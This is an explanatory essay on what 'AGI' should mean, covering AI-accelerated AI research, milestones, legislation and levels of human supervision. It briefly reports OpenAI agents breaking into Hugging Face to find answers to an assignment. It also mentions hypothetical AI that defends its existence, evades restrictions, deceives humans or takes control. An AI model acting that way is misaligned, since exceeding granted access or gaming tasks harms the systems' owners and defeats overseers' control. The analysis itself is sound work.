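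The last step is less certain than the others. A better designer may also face harder design problems, and the explosion would stop if the problems got harder faster than the designers improved. Good inferred that a machine far beyond human ability could build a better one, but he didn't say that a machine has to do this to be intelligent.

Good's idea received much more public attention in June 2026, when Anthropic reported how much of its own development work it was giving to its AI model, Claude. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the report popularized the phrase "recursive self-improvement" on social media. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the phrase for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. This is stricter than the usual meaning, in which each AI produces a better one, possibly with people helping at every stage.

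General intelligence doesn't require the ability to redesign oneself, since humans are generally intelligent and can't redesign their brains.

Brains do rewire themselves whenever people learn, but if that counts as self-redesign, the requirement adds nothing to continual learning. Kriuk asks for more: a system that changes its own structure to suit the problem. He complains that a large language model doesn't turn into a decision tree, a simple chart of yes-or-no questions, when one would suit the problem better. But an accountant can use a decision tree by drawing it on paper, without becoming one, and a language model can write a program that does the same job.

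Whether AGI must be able to do AI research depends on how AGI is defined. The argument from humans also seems to count against this requirement, because most people can't do AI research either. But an AI that matched the experts in *every* field would match AI researchers too, so it could build better AI. Anyone who defines AGI this way doesn't need to require that ability separately.

The same reasoning fails for a definition based on the average adult, who doesn't know how to train neural networks. It also fails for definitions that require expert performance at most tasks rather than all of them, since AI research could be one of the exceptions. An AI that matched every expert could do the research, but it might never get permission or enough computing power.

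Being able to improve AI isn't sufficient for general intelligence either. For years, researchers have used programs to search for better neural network designs and settings. Such a program can find a design that works better than any its creators thought of and still be unable to answer a question about the weather.

### How much AI research AI did in 2026

There is now substantial evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but much of it is more about the speedup than about who directs the work.

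In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) put the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of about 37%, and the third model gave it about 47%.

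METR then looked at how quickly the loss fell across 13 OpenAI models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast.

These figures don't show how much of the research people did or directed. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) gives a possible explanation in which people did most of it. OpenAI had reportedly struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Once it had fixed this, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use the computing power that had built up in the meantime. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation. This seems fair, especially since Greg Brockman had described a model from around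 March 2026 as the result of two years of research.

The measurements may also be misleading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of data. Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what a model gains in later training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a broader measure of capability. Even Pachocki describes the avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as still to come, perhaps as soon as 2027.

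Anthropic has published more about how people and AI divide the work. In its June report, the company said its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's new code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal poll of 130 research staff, in which the median respondent estimated that AI roughly quadrupled their output.

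Producing eight times as much code does not mean doing eight times as much research. In a discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, one commenter proposed a simple model in which half of the work is not coding and has to keep pace with the code. Faster coding could then at most double code output. If Anthropic's code output rose eightfold, its staff were probably using code differently, for example by testing many more ideas in code without finding good ones any more often.

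Anthropic also sorts tasks into three levels by how much they leave the person or AI doing them to decide. A junior employee might fix a broken export button. Someone more experienced might find out why a network slows down under heavy load, choosing how to investigate. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Claude had become good at the middle level. When a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a little background. Claude found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours, rather than the two or three days the work would normally take, but the engineer had chosen the problem.

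A team from METR spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when the team included models from other companies. Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

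If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four without adding computing power any faster, algorithms have to contribute three. Cotra assumes that algorithms improve two to three times as fast.
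2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and also computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more work. Cotra's rough guess is a tenfold speed-up.

Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelvefold, which is surprisingly close. But the calculation depends on a simple model, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

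The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used the same METR report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) to calculate that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale gives about the same figure, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74. Because the estimate comes from METR's figures, it isn't independent evidence. The result surprised the forecasters, whose most aggressive model three months earlier had implied less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

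They now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means roughly that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI. The 1.7 figure is for an earlier stage, in which people still did part of the research and directed much of the rest.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggested a different cause for Anthropic's acceleration. The speed of OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length, and nobody credited AI researchers with that. The speed of Anthropic's progress doubled in late 2025, so it may just have got the same benefit later. This could explain how the acceleration began. METR's team also thought that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and its 80% figure is about what was sustaining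 the faster pace by October 2026. The team's reasons for that figure are redacted.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of how much of the company's research is done by AI. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026), Claude led 26% of the work, and none of it was fully autonomous. That may partly reflect what Anthropic permits. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says that the industry must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. A company with this policy would keep people involved even if Claude could do the work without them.

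Even if Claude needed them, this would be weak evidence that it lacks general intelligence. A new researcher at Anthropic also works on problems that senior colleagues chose, and couldn't build the next Claude alone.

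## The view that separate milestones should replace one threshold

All four proposed requirements assume that general intelligence exists. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks there is no such thing, "artificial or natural". She told Scientific American that different problems need different abilities, and that one ability can interfere with another. Young children, for example, have minds that change quickly, which makes them flexible learners but poor long-term planners. She considers AGI little more than a good marketing slogan.

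Her example is good evidence against the view that intelligence is a single quantity and that a mind with more of it does everything better. It is much weaker evidence against general intelligence in the sense of competence across many kinds of task. A Swiss army knife is a general-purpose tool even though no single blade does everything and a longer saw would leave less room for the scissors. A child and an adult can also have different strengths and both be broadly competent. But if abilities do trade off, there may be no fact about which of two broadly competent systems is more intelligent.

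### Whether AGI would be a milestone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay for their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that it wasn't crazy to think OpenAI's o3 model was AGI, but they didn't think it mattered much. Nobody could doubt that the Manhattan Project's atomic bomb worked, and it changed world politics almost immediately. They don't expect AGI's arrival to be as clear or its effects as immediate, and they ask why people would still be arguing about whether it had arrived if it were so momentous.

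They expect no sudden economic effect because companies first have to develop products, train staff and reorganise, which took decades with electricity and computers. As for danger, they distinguish a system's capability, which is how well it solves the tasks it gets, from its power, which is how much it can change its surroundings. Power depends on what people connect the system to, so they think people can keep a very capable system under control by limiting its power.

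Narayanan and Kapoor also find a flaw in each of the usual ways to define AGI. Some definitions, such as OpenAI's, depend on the system's impact, which also depends on what society allows. No AI could do a medical researcher's whole job, for example, if society refused to let AI run large experiments on patients. Other definitions depend on what happens inside the system, which is hard to observe. Definitions based on test results are flawed because developers build systems to do well on the tests.

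These are good reasons not to plan around a company's announcement. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because of the model's hacking abilities, and didn't first have to decide whether Astra was AGI. But a threshold can be real without being sudden or obvious. There is a real difference between people who can read and people who can't, even though nobody can name the day a child became literate and being able to read may take years to change the child's life.

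Capability and power are also harder to separate than the essay suggests, because a sufficiently capable system can take access that nobody gave it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face break-in involved more than a thousand OpenAI agents looking for answers to an assignment.

In an interview, Narayanan described a future in which chief executives could leave most of their big decisions to AI systems that act as oracles. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, objects that such systems would be AGI, or close to it, even if people let them only give advice. That seems right, and it suggests that the essay really disputes predictions about how fast AI will change the world and who will be in charge, and that someone could accept its answers and still think AGI is coming soon.

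### One claim, several verdicts

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined how much the verdict on AI depends on the definition. The paper sorts definitions of AGI into five families by what they count as an achievement, and adds a sixth position that refuses to set a threshold. Aguilera Briones chose an example from each family and rated it low, partial or high on five criteria:

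- whether people could turn it into a test with a clear result
- whether it requires breadth
- whether it states a position on autonomy
- whether it specifies whom or what to compare the system with
- whether it will still mean the same thing later

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it and who can change the rules. There is no overall score, because adding up the ratings would hide the disagreements.

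Aguilera Briones then applied the definitions to the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim is a reconstruction of an argument that was common from 2023 to 2025, not a particular person's statement.

| What the family counts | Example | How clear it is on autonomy | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on tasks | Popular claims of human-level performance | Low | AGI, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
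| Doing paid work | OpenAI's charter | Partial | Undecided without evidence that AI can replace workers |
| Position on a grid of levels | Morris and colleagues | High | Only "Emerging AGI" |
| A full profile of human abilities | Hendrycks and colleagues | Partial | Not AGI |
| Learning new skills efficiently | Chollet | Partial | Not AGI |
| Nothing, because it rejects a threshold | The view that intelligence depends on values | Not rated | No verdict |

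The phrase "well-educated adult" makes the claim sound more convincing than it should. Hendrycks and colleagues require a model to match such an adult's whole range of abilities, including memory. A model that beats the adult at a law exam but forgets the conversation by the next day would fail that standard, though it could still meet one that only required it to beat the adult at many tasks.

Only Morris and colleagues' framework got a high rating for autonomy, because it puts autonomy on its own scale. Most of the other definitions don't make clear whether a system that works only when prompted counts as general intelligence, which helps explain why people keep arguing about oracles.

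The verdicts are already dated because they rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025. One reason for "not AGI" was that the best entry in a 2025 competition solved only 24% of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. That was long before Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3.

A bigger limitation is that one person selected the definitions, constructed the claim and did all the scoring. Aguilera Briones acknowledges this and says nobody has tested whether other people would give the same ratings. The paper gives OpenAI's charter a partial rating on the grounds that its position on autonomy is unstated, although the charter's definition begins with the words "highly autonomous systems". Another scorer might rate it high, or might also choose "partial" but because "autonomous" leaves open whether the system must choose its own goals. The main finding depends much less on the ratings, since a definition requiring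 many abilities and one requiring all of them will clearly classify a system that has most of them differently.

### Disputes about words and disputes about facts

The philosopher David Chalmers's paper *Verbal Disputes* (2011) proposes a way to find out whether people are only disagreeing about a word. It starts with an example from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel went, but they can still disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel. He doesn't if it means passing in front of the squirrel, beside it and behind it, because the squirrel faces him the whole time.

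Chalmers's method is to ban the disputed word and ask both sides to state their disagreement without it. If they can find a claim from the original dispute that they still disagree about, the dispute was about more than the word. If they can't, it was probably only verbal.

Suppose an AI solves most of the tasks people set it, in almost every field, but never starts one. Nadia says it has general intelligence, and Owen says it doesn't. Under the method, they can't use "general intelligence", "AGI", or phrases such as "truly intelligent" that would bring back the same idea. They already agree on what the system does and doesn't do, so Owen has to explain what else he thinks is wrong with it.

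He might mean only that somebody always has to decide what the system works on. Nadia already knows this, so they would just have been using the word differently and would have nothing left to argue about. Or he might predict that the system will do badly on projects that last for months, because it won't look for problems nobody has mentioned. Nadia may doubt this, and they can settle it by giving the system such a project.

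Owen and Nadia could also disagree about what people should do. If Owen thinks nobody should put the system in charge of a hospital, and Nadia would be happy to, banning the word won't settle their disagreement. Evidence about the system's abilities may not settle it either, because they may disagree about how much risk is acceptable or whether a human should be responsible.

Chalmers allows that some concepts are so basic that people can't express their disagreement without them. General intelligence doesn't seem to be one of them, since nearly everyone in this debate can explain it in terms of tasks, goals, work or learning. Even Edward Feser could state his objection without the term, by saying that computers never grasp what symbols mean. Nadia might still disagree, in which case their dispute would not be merely verbal.

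Agreeing on definitions would therefore remove only part of the disagreement about AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, found that much of the apparent disagreement about predictions comes from different definitions, but that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often still reach very different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.

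### Naming each achievement

If one word covers several achievements, people can give each its own name. Hendrycks and colleagues do this alongside their definition of AGI, and they say that some of these kinds of AI could arrive before AGI and others after it:

- **Self-Sustaining AI** can operate indefinitely by itself, acquire resources and defend its existence.
- **Recursive AI** can carry out the whole process of AI research and development independently, and so create much more advanced AI without human input.
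- **Replacement AI** does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones, so that human labour has no economic value.

They also name AI that could create a pandemic or wage cyberwarfare, and superintelligence, which greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains.

In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by Ajeya Cotra, proposed another milestone, a "completely self-sufficient AI population". This is a set of AI systems, with their chips, power stations and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AIs would have to repair the power grid, mine very pure quartz, turn it into chips and find substitutes when materials ran out. According to the post, this might happen within five years and is more likely than not to happen within ten.

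This is more demanding than Self-Sustaining AI, which could rent servers with money it earned online. Such a system would support itself roughly as a person with a job does, but it would still depend on human workers for electricity.

Some of these milestones come close to guaranteeing others, but many don't.

| If this exists | Must this exist too? | Why or why not |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | Recursive AI: no | Most well-educated adults can't do AI research |
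| Recursive AI | AGI: no | It could be brilliant at AI research and bad at understanding speech |
| AGI | Replacement AI: no | It might have no body, or cost more than a human worker |
| Replacement AI | AGI: almost certainly | It does almost every task, but it could have an unusual gap |
| Superintelligence | AGI: almost certainly | "Virtually all domains" leaves room for an exception, such as memory |
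| Self-Sustaining AI | AGI: no | Earning money and avoiding deletion might take only a few skills |
| Self-sufficient population | Replacement AI: no | It has to maintain itself, but it doesn't have to cut hair or teach children |
| Replacement AI | Self-sufficient population: no | People might still be running some of the power stations |

The table shows what follows from the definitions, not what is likely to happen. For example, recursive AI doesn't have to be AGI, but it might well build AGI soon afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that either could come without the other, although they doubt that AI can speed up AI research without limit. Eric Drexler argued in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute that automating research could lead to an intelligence explosion without any AGI agents.

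Self-sufficiency doesn't by definition guarantee general intelligence either. Bacteria have copied themselves without human help for billions of years. An AI population would need very broad abilities to sustain itself only because chips and power stations are much harder to make than bacteria.

If each milestone has its own name, whether AI must work without human supervision depends on the milestone. Recursive AI must work without it, because the definition rules out human input, but AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it doesn't have to.

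Since people also call self-improvement "recursive" when humans help with it, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who means the autonomous kind must specify where and how much humans are involved.

### Different criteria for different purposes

English law holds people criminally responsible from the age of 10, and lets them drive a car at 17 and buy alcohol at 18. Nobody needs to decide which of these ages is the real beginning of adulthood, because each limit serves a different purpose.

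The newsletter Planned Obsolescence chose self-sufficiency as its milestone because AI systems might kill everyone, and any that did so before they were self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. Whether AI reaches this milestone depends partly on how widely people have deployed it. The newsletter considers that an advantage in a forecast, but it would be a flaw in a definition of intelligence. The milestone is also an incomplete guide to danger, because AIs could take control while still relying on people for physical work.

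Aguilera Briones notes that a criterion for triggering precautions should apply early, even if this causes some false alarms, while a criterion for settling public claims shouldn't. A smoke alarm is useful even if burnt toast sometimes sets it off, but an insurer needs more evidence of a fire than the alarm before paying for a new kitchen.

Definitions in laws need particular care. The computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that no regulation could fit all the definitions of AGI. A few words changed the scope of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 and which has not become law. Early that month, their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence to include AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which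 would have covered AGI. Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the definition in the introduced bill covered AI that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, or that could destroy or disempower humanity, so matching human performance was no longer enough on its own.

The bill would also ban any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) lists the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions.

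The list therefore includes self-improvement in two forms, although Reason points out that the bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it. None of the five traits that these two articles describe is autonomy or goal initiation as such. That makes sense in a safety law, because the agents that hacked Hugging Face were trying to complete an assignment, and a ban on AI with its own goals might not have covered them.

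The wording about research covers much more than Recursive AI, because a system can greatly accelerate research while people supervise every step. Reason argues that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already have, since the bill's sponsors said in a press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. "Modifying its own functions" could be just as broad. A court might have to decide whether the phrase includes ordinary continual learning, and developers could face up to 20 years in prison depending on the answer.

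A narrower proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, avoids some of these problems. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it would direct a government centre to track how well AI systems can develop later AI models autonomously. Federal evaluators could also ask companies how much of this work happens without human review. They could measure this one ability and this one part of supervision without deciding whether a system is AGI.

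### Why the word still needs a meaning

People can't stop asking what AGI means while they use the term to set goals and make forecasts. OpenAI's mission is to build it, investors pay for progress towards it, and Microsoft's contract with OpenAI once depended on it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asked how the expert panel in that contract was supposed to decide whether AGI had been achieved. It also cited the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who argues that people stop regarding an ability as real intelligence once machines have it. Unless someone fixes a definition in advance, it is hard to tell whether a sceptic has found a genuine weakness or has just changed the standard.

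Supporters of separate milestones can agree with this and still avoid the term "AGI". A forecast of when AIs could survive without humans is clearer than a forecast of AGI, and a company could name the particular abilities it is trying to build. But separate milestones can still be vague. People could argue for years about whether AI does "almost all" tasks, and Planned Obsolescence expects a period in which nobody is sure whether the few humans still working in the AI industry are replaceable.

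A list of milestones also can't fully replace the term "general intelligence." An employer who hires a capable person doesn't know what problems will come up next year, but expects that person to cope with most of them. A farmer who learned that an AI can wage cyberwarfare and do AI research still wouldn't know whether it could help save a failing farm. The general term is useful for that kind of prediction as long as success at familiar tasks predicts success at unfamiliar ones. It does so less reliably for AI than for people, so the farmer should probably test the AI on some farm problems first.

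## Whether needing supervision shows a lack of intelligence

A farmer who tried an AI on farm problems would probably supervise it, and would then have to work out how much of any success to credit to the AI. The views described so far disagree most sharply about this. Quattrociocchi and colleagues count LLMs' reliance on people against them, while Chen and colleagues don't think a system is any less intelligent because it needs someone to set the task.

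### Being supervised and needing supervision

Two pilots on a passenger plane check each other's work throughout the flight, but nobody concludes that pilots lack intelligence. Airlines want the second pilot because a mistake could kill hundreds of people, so even a tiny risk is worth reducing.

Checks can also improve the results of people who already do well without them. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), Haynes and colleagues had surgical teams in eight hospitals stop at set points to confirm things such as the patient's identity and the planned operation. The death rate fell from 1.5% before the checklist was introduced to 0.8% afterward.

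Having a supervisor is weak evidence of needing one. A better test is to remove the supervision and see whether the work gets worse. Suppose a bank requires a second employee to sign every transfer over £10,000. If the second employee goes home but the rule stays, the first can't make any large transfers, however competent they are, so the test only works if the rule is dropped too. The transfers might then be as accurate as before, in which case the first employee didn't need the supervision, or mistakes might start reaching customers.

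The second signature therefore always gives permission, and sometimes it also stops an error. The best clue to whether it stops errors is how often the second employee refuses to sign and turns out to be right.

A system that fails the removal test lacks some ability, but the missing ability may not be general intelligence. For example, a first-year surgical trainee has general intelligence but would fail the test in the operating theatre.

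### What each part of supervision contributes

The test works best on one human contribution at a time. Each can make up for a lack of ability or for something else.

| What the human does | A gap that isn't a failure of ability | A gap that is |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the task | The system has no reason to start | Asked what most needs doing, it picks something pointless |
| Specifies the task | Only the user knows which year the tax return covers | It misreads a request that most people would understand |
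| Helps on the way | It doesn't have the password | It loses track of what it was doing |
| Checks the result | The law requires a human signature | It doesn't notice its own errors |
| Corrects the result | It has no permission to change a form it has submitted | It can't fix an error that someone points out |

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough idea of how common some of these gaps are. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons people interrupted Claude Code, its programming agent, in 500,000 cases, and the reasons the agent stopped at the end of 500,000 completed turns, or stretches of work.

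When Claude stopped on its own, it most often did so to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). In 12% of cases it lacked a password or other access, and in 11% it wanted approval before acting, neither of which shows a lack of ability. Another 13% of the stops were to clarify vague or incomplete requests, which could be the user's fault or Claude's.

People most often interrupted Claude to provide "missing technical context or corrections" (32% of interruptions). This category doesn't separate facts that Claude couldn't have worked out with any amount of intelligence, such as the existence of an undocumented server, from corrections of its failures, such as code that deletes the wrong files. Another 19% of interruptions had little to do with Claude's ability, because the users had enough help to carry on alone, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds.

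People also check a system's work for different reasons. They often require approval because an action is hard to undo, not because they expect the system to get it wrong. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes whether a human must approve an action, which designers decide, from whether anyone can reverse it, which depends on the action itself. A company might reasonably want a second person's approval before even its best engineer deletes its customer records. It might also want a human to take legal responsibility, since it can't sack or sue a program.

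A system that can fix any mistake once somebody points it out may need more help than it appears to, because finding a mistake can take more work than fixing it.

### How a little checking can supply much of the competence

Suppose a task has 100 steps, a system gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single uncorrected error ruins the result. If errors are independent, the system succeeds alone with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If a human catches and fixes nine in ten errors, the chance of an uncorrected error falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the chance of success rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

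| Errors the human catches | Chance that the task succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Half | 61% |
| Nine in ten | 90% |
| 99 in 100 | 99% |

If the human who catches nine errors in ten supervises 100 such tasks, about 37 would succeed without help and about 54 more would succeed only because the human stepped in. The human would correct less than one step per task on average, so someone watching would see the system do about 99% of the steps and could easily conclude that the human hardly mattered.

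Human help matters even more in longer tasks. Over 1,000 steps, the system would succeed about 37% of the time with its human helper and about once in 23,000 attempts without one.

A system that caught nine in ten of its own errors would do as well as one that relied on a human to catch them, so noticing errors belongs among the abilities that make up general intelligence. People also make mistakes at many steps of a long job, and they finish it partly because they notice and fix them.

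Real tasks are often more forgiving than the example because many errors do no lasting harm, but they can also be less forgiving. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) point out in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that simple errors can compound over many steps when no user intervenes, but that involving users can make the result worse if the material is too complex for them to understand. In the example, a human who catches nine errors in ten but spoils one correct step in 100 would lower the success rate to 33%, slightly worse than having no human.

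### Levels of autonomy

Engineers have long used scales to describe how work is divided between people and machines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank developed for operating undersea equipment remotely. Morris and colleagues proposed six levels of autonomy for AI alongside their grid of performance and generality, and matched each level with the kind of general system likely to make it workable.

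| Level | Who does what | Example | General AI likely to make it workable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | The human does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None needed |
| 1. Tool | The human controls the task and the AI does routine parts | Checking grammar | None needed, since narrow AI is enough |
| 2. Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Summarising documents | Emerging AGI |
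| 3. Collaborator | Human and AI work as equals | Training with a chess program | Competent AGI |
| 4. Expert | The AI leads and the human gives guidance or does parts of the task | Advancing scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
| 5. Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | A personal assistant that works by itself | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

Capability makes the higher levels of autonomy possible, but it doesn't determine which level people should use. Morris and colleagues give the example of a driving test, where an examiner would still want the learner to drive even if cars could drive themselves anywhere.

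Morris and colleagues thought "Competent AGI" was the level closest to what most people mean by AGI, and that a system at this level could probably work only as a collaborator. On this scheme, a system could be AGI well before anyone could sensibly leave it to work alone. The last column is a prediction from 2023, however, and they expected general systems to perform unevenly and so be suited to more autonomy on the tasks they do best.

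Knowing when to ask for help, an ability their grid requires, depends on a system's awareness of its limits, including how well it can predict its performance and judge it afterwards. In the 100-step task, suppose the system marks five steps as doubtful, and those five contain nine in ten of its errors. A human who checks only the marked steps and fixes every error there gets the same 90% success rate with a twentieth as much checking. The system could also use this knowledge without a human, by redoing the doubtful steps.

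There is some evidence that agents can tell when they are likely to be wrong and ask for help. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. But the company warns that Claude may not be stopping to ask at the right moments.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice that designers make. They define it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and they name their five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. (Morris and colleagues name theirs after the AI's role, so a "consultant" is the AI in one scheme and the human in the other.)

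"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" shows how one agent, with the same model and tools, could handle a request to explain the economic impact of generative AI at different levels of autonomy. When the user is an operator, the agent suggests search terms while the user plans the research. When the user is a consultant, the agent does the research but asks which topics to explore further. When the user is an approver, the agent works mostly alone but asks for passwords and confirms the format of the report. When the user is an observer, the agent writes the whole report, and the user can only watch or use an emergency off switch.

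This shows that low autonomy doesn't imply low ability. But the observer level would be a poor requirement for AGI, because an agent at that level cannot consult its user, whereas Morris and colleagues' fully autonomous agent still consults people when appropriate.

Feng and colleagues also propose an "assisted evaluation", which is close to a working version of the removal test. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without any human involvement. If it doesn't reach a chosen success rate, a user begins to approve or reject its actions, then becomes more involved in each further round until the agent reaches that rate. The least involvement the agent needs to reach it determines the agent's level.

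A weak agent could fail the first round by making too many mistakes, but a strong one could also fail because its designers programmed it to wait for approval. The evaluation therefore measures both ability and design. Feng and colleagues recognise a similar problem in companies' safety tests. They argue that an agent that can make money only after a user clicks "approve" is about as risky as one that doesn't need the click.

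### Autonomy and generality as separate scores

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) also separate autonomy from generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. They rate both from 0 to 5, along with an agent's effect on its environment and the complexity of the goals it can handle.

| System | Autonomy | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 |
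| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 2 |

The car is the most autonomous of the four but less general than either language model. ChatGPT-3.5 is the least autonomous and is tied for the most general. This is decent evidence that the two properties can vary separately, but it doesn't show that they always do. None of the four reaches a 4 for generality, which would mean handling most kinds of human cognitive task, and generality at that level might require more autonomy.

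The autonomy scores also combine kinds of dependence on people that the removal test would separate. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention that people had to start and end AlphaGo's games, deal with technical problems and make sure it followed tournament rules, but none of this made AlphaGo worse at Go. They attribute ChatGPT-3.5's low score mainly to people having to start its tasks and check its answers for accuracy. Without anyone to start a task, ChatGPT-3.5 would do nothing, but only the need for checking is a failure of ability, because without it false answers would go uncorrected.

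Kasirzadeh and Gabriel borrow a distinction from philosophy between "negative" freedom, which is freedom from outside constraints, and "positive" freedom, which is the capacity to pursue goals without assistance. A prisoner who could run a company has a lot of positive freedom but very little negative freedom. Permitted autonomy is a kind of negative freedom, while unsupervised problem solving requires positive freedom.

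### What agents may do and what they can do

Anthropic's data show how much freedom users give a capable agent in practice. Half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 25 minutes in early autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026. The increase was smooth, whereas Anthropic would have expected a jump at each model release if ability had been the only cause.

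Users also gave Claude more freedom as they got used to it. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This suggests that they had switched from approving every action to watching and stepping in when something went wrong.

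Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise. It cites METR's estimate that an Anthropic model could complete much longer tasks than people usually gave it, but acknowledges that the figures aren't directly comparable, because METR measures a task by how long it would take a human, not by how long the model runs.

Some of this overhang may not be real. METR's estimate was for tasks that the model completed half the time, and a user who expects an agent to fail that often has good reason to supervise it. The length of a turn also doesn't measure the quality of the work. The data show that permission can change without a change in ability, but not how well Claude would have done with more freedom.

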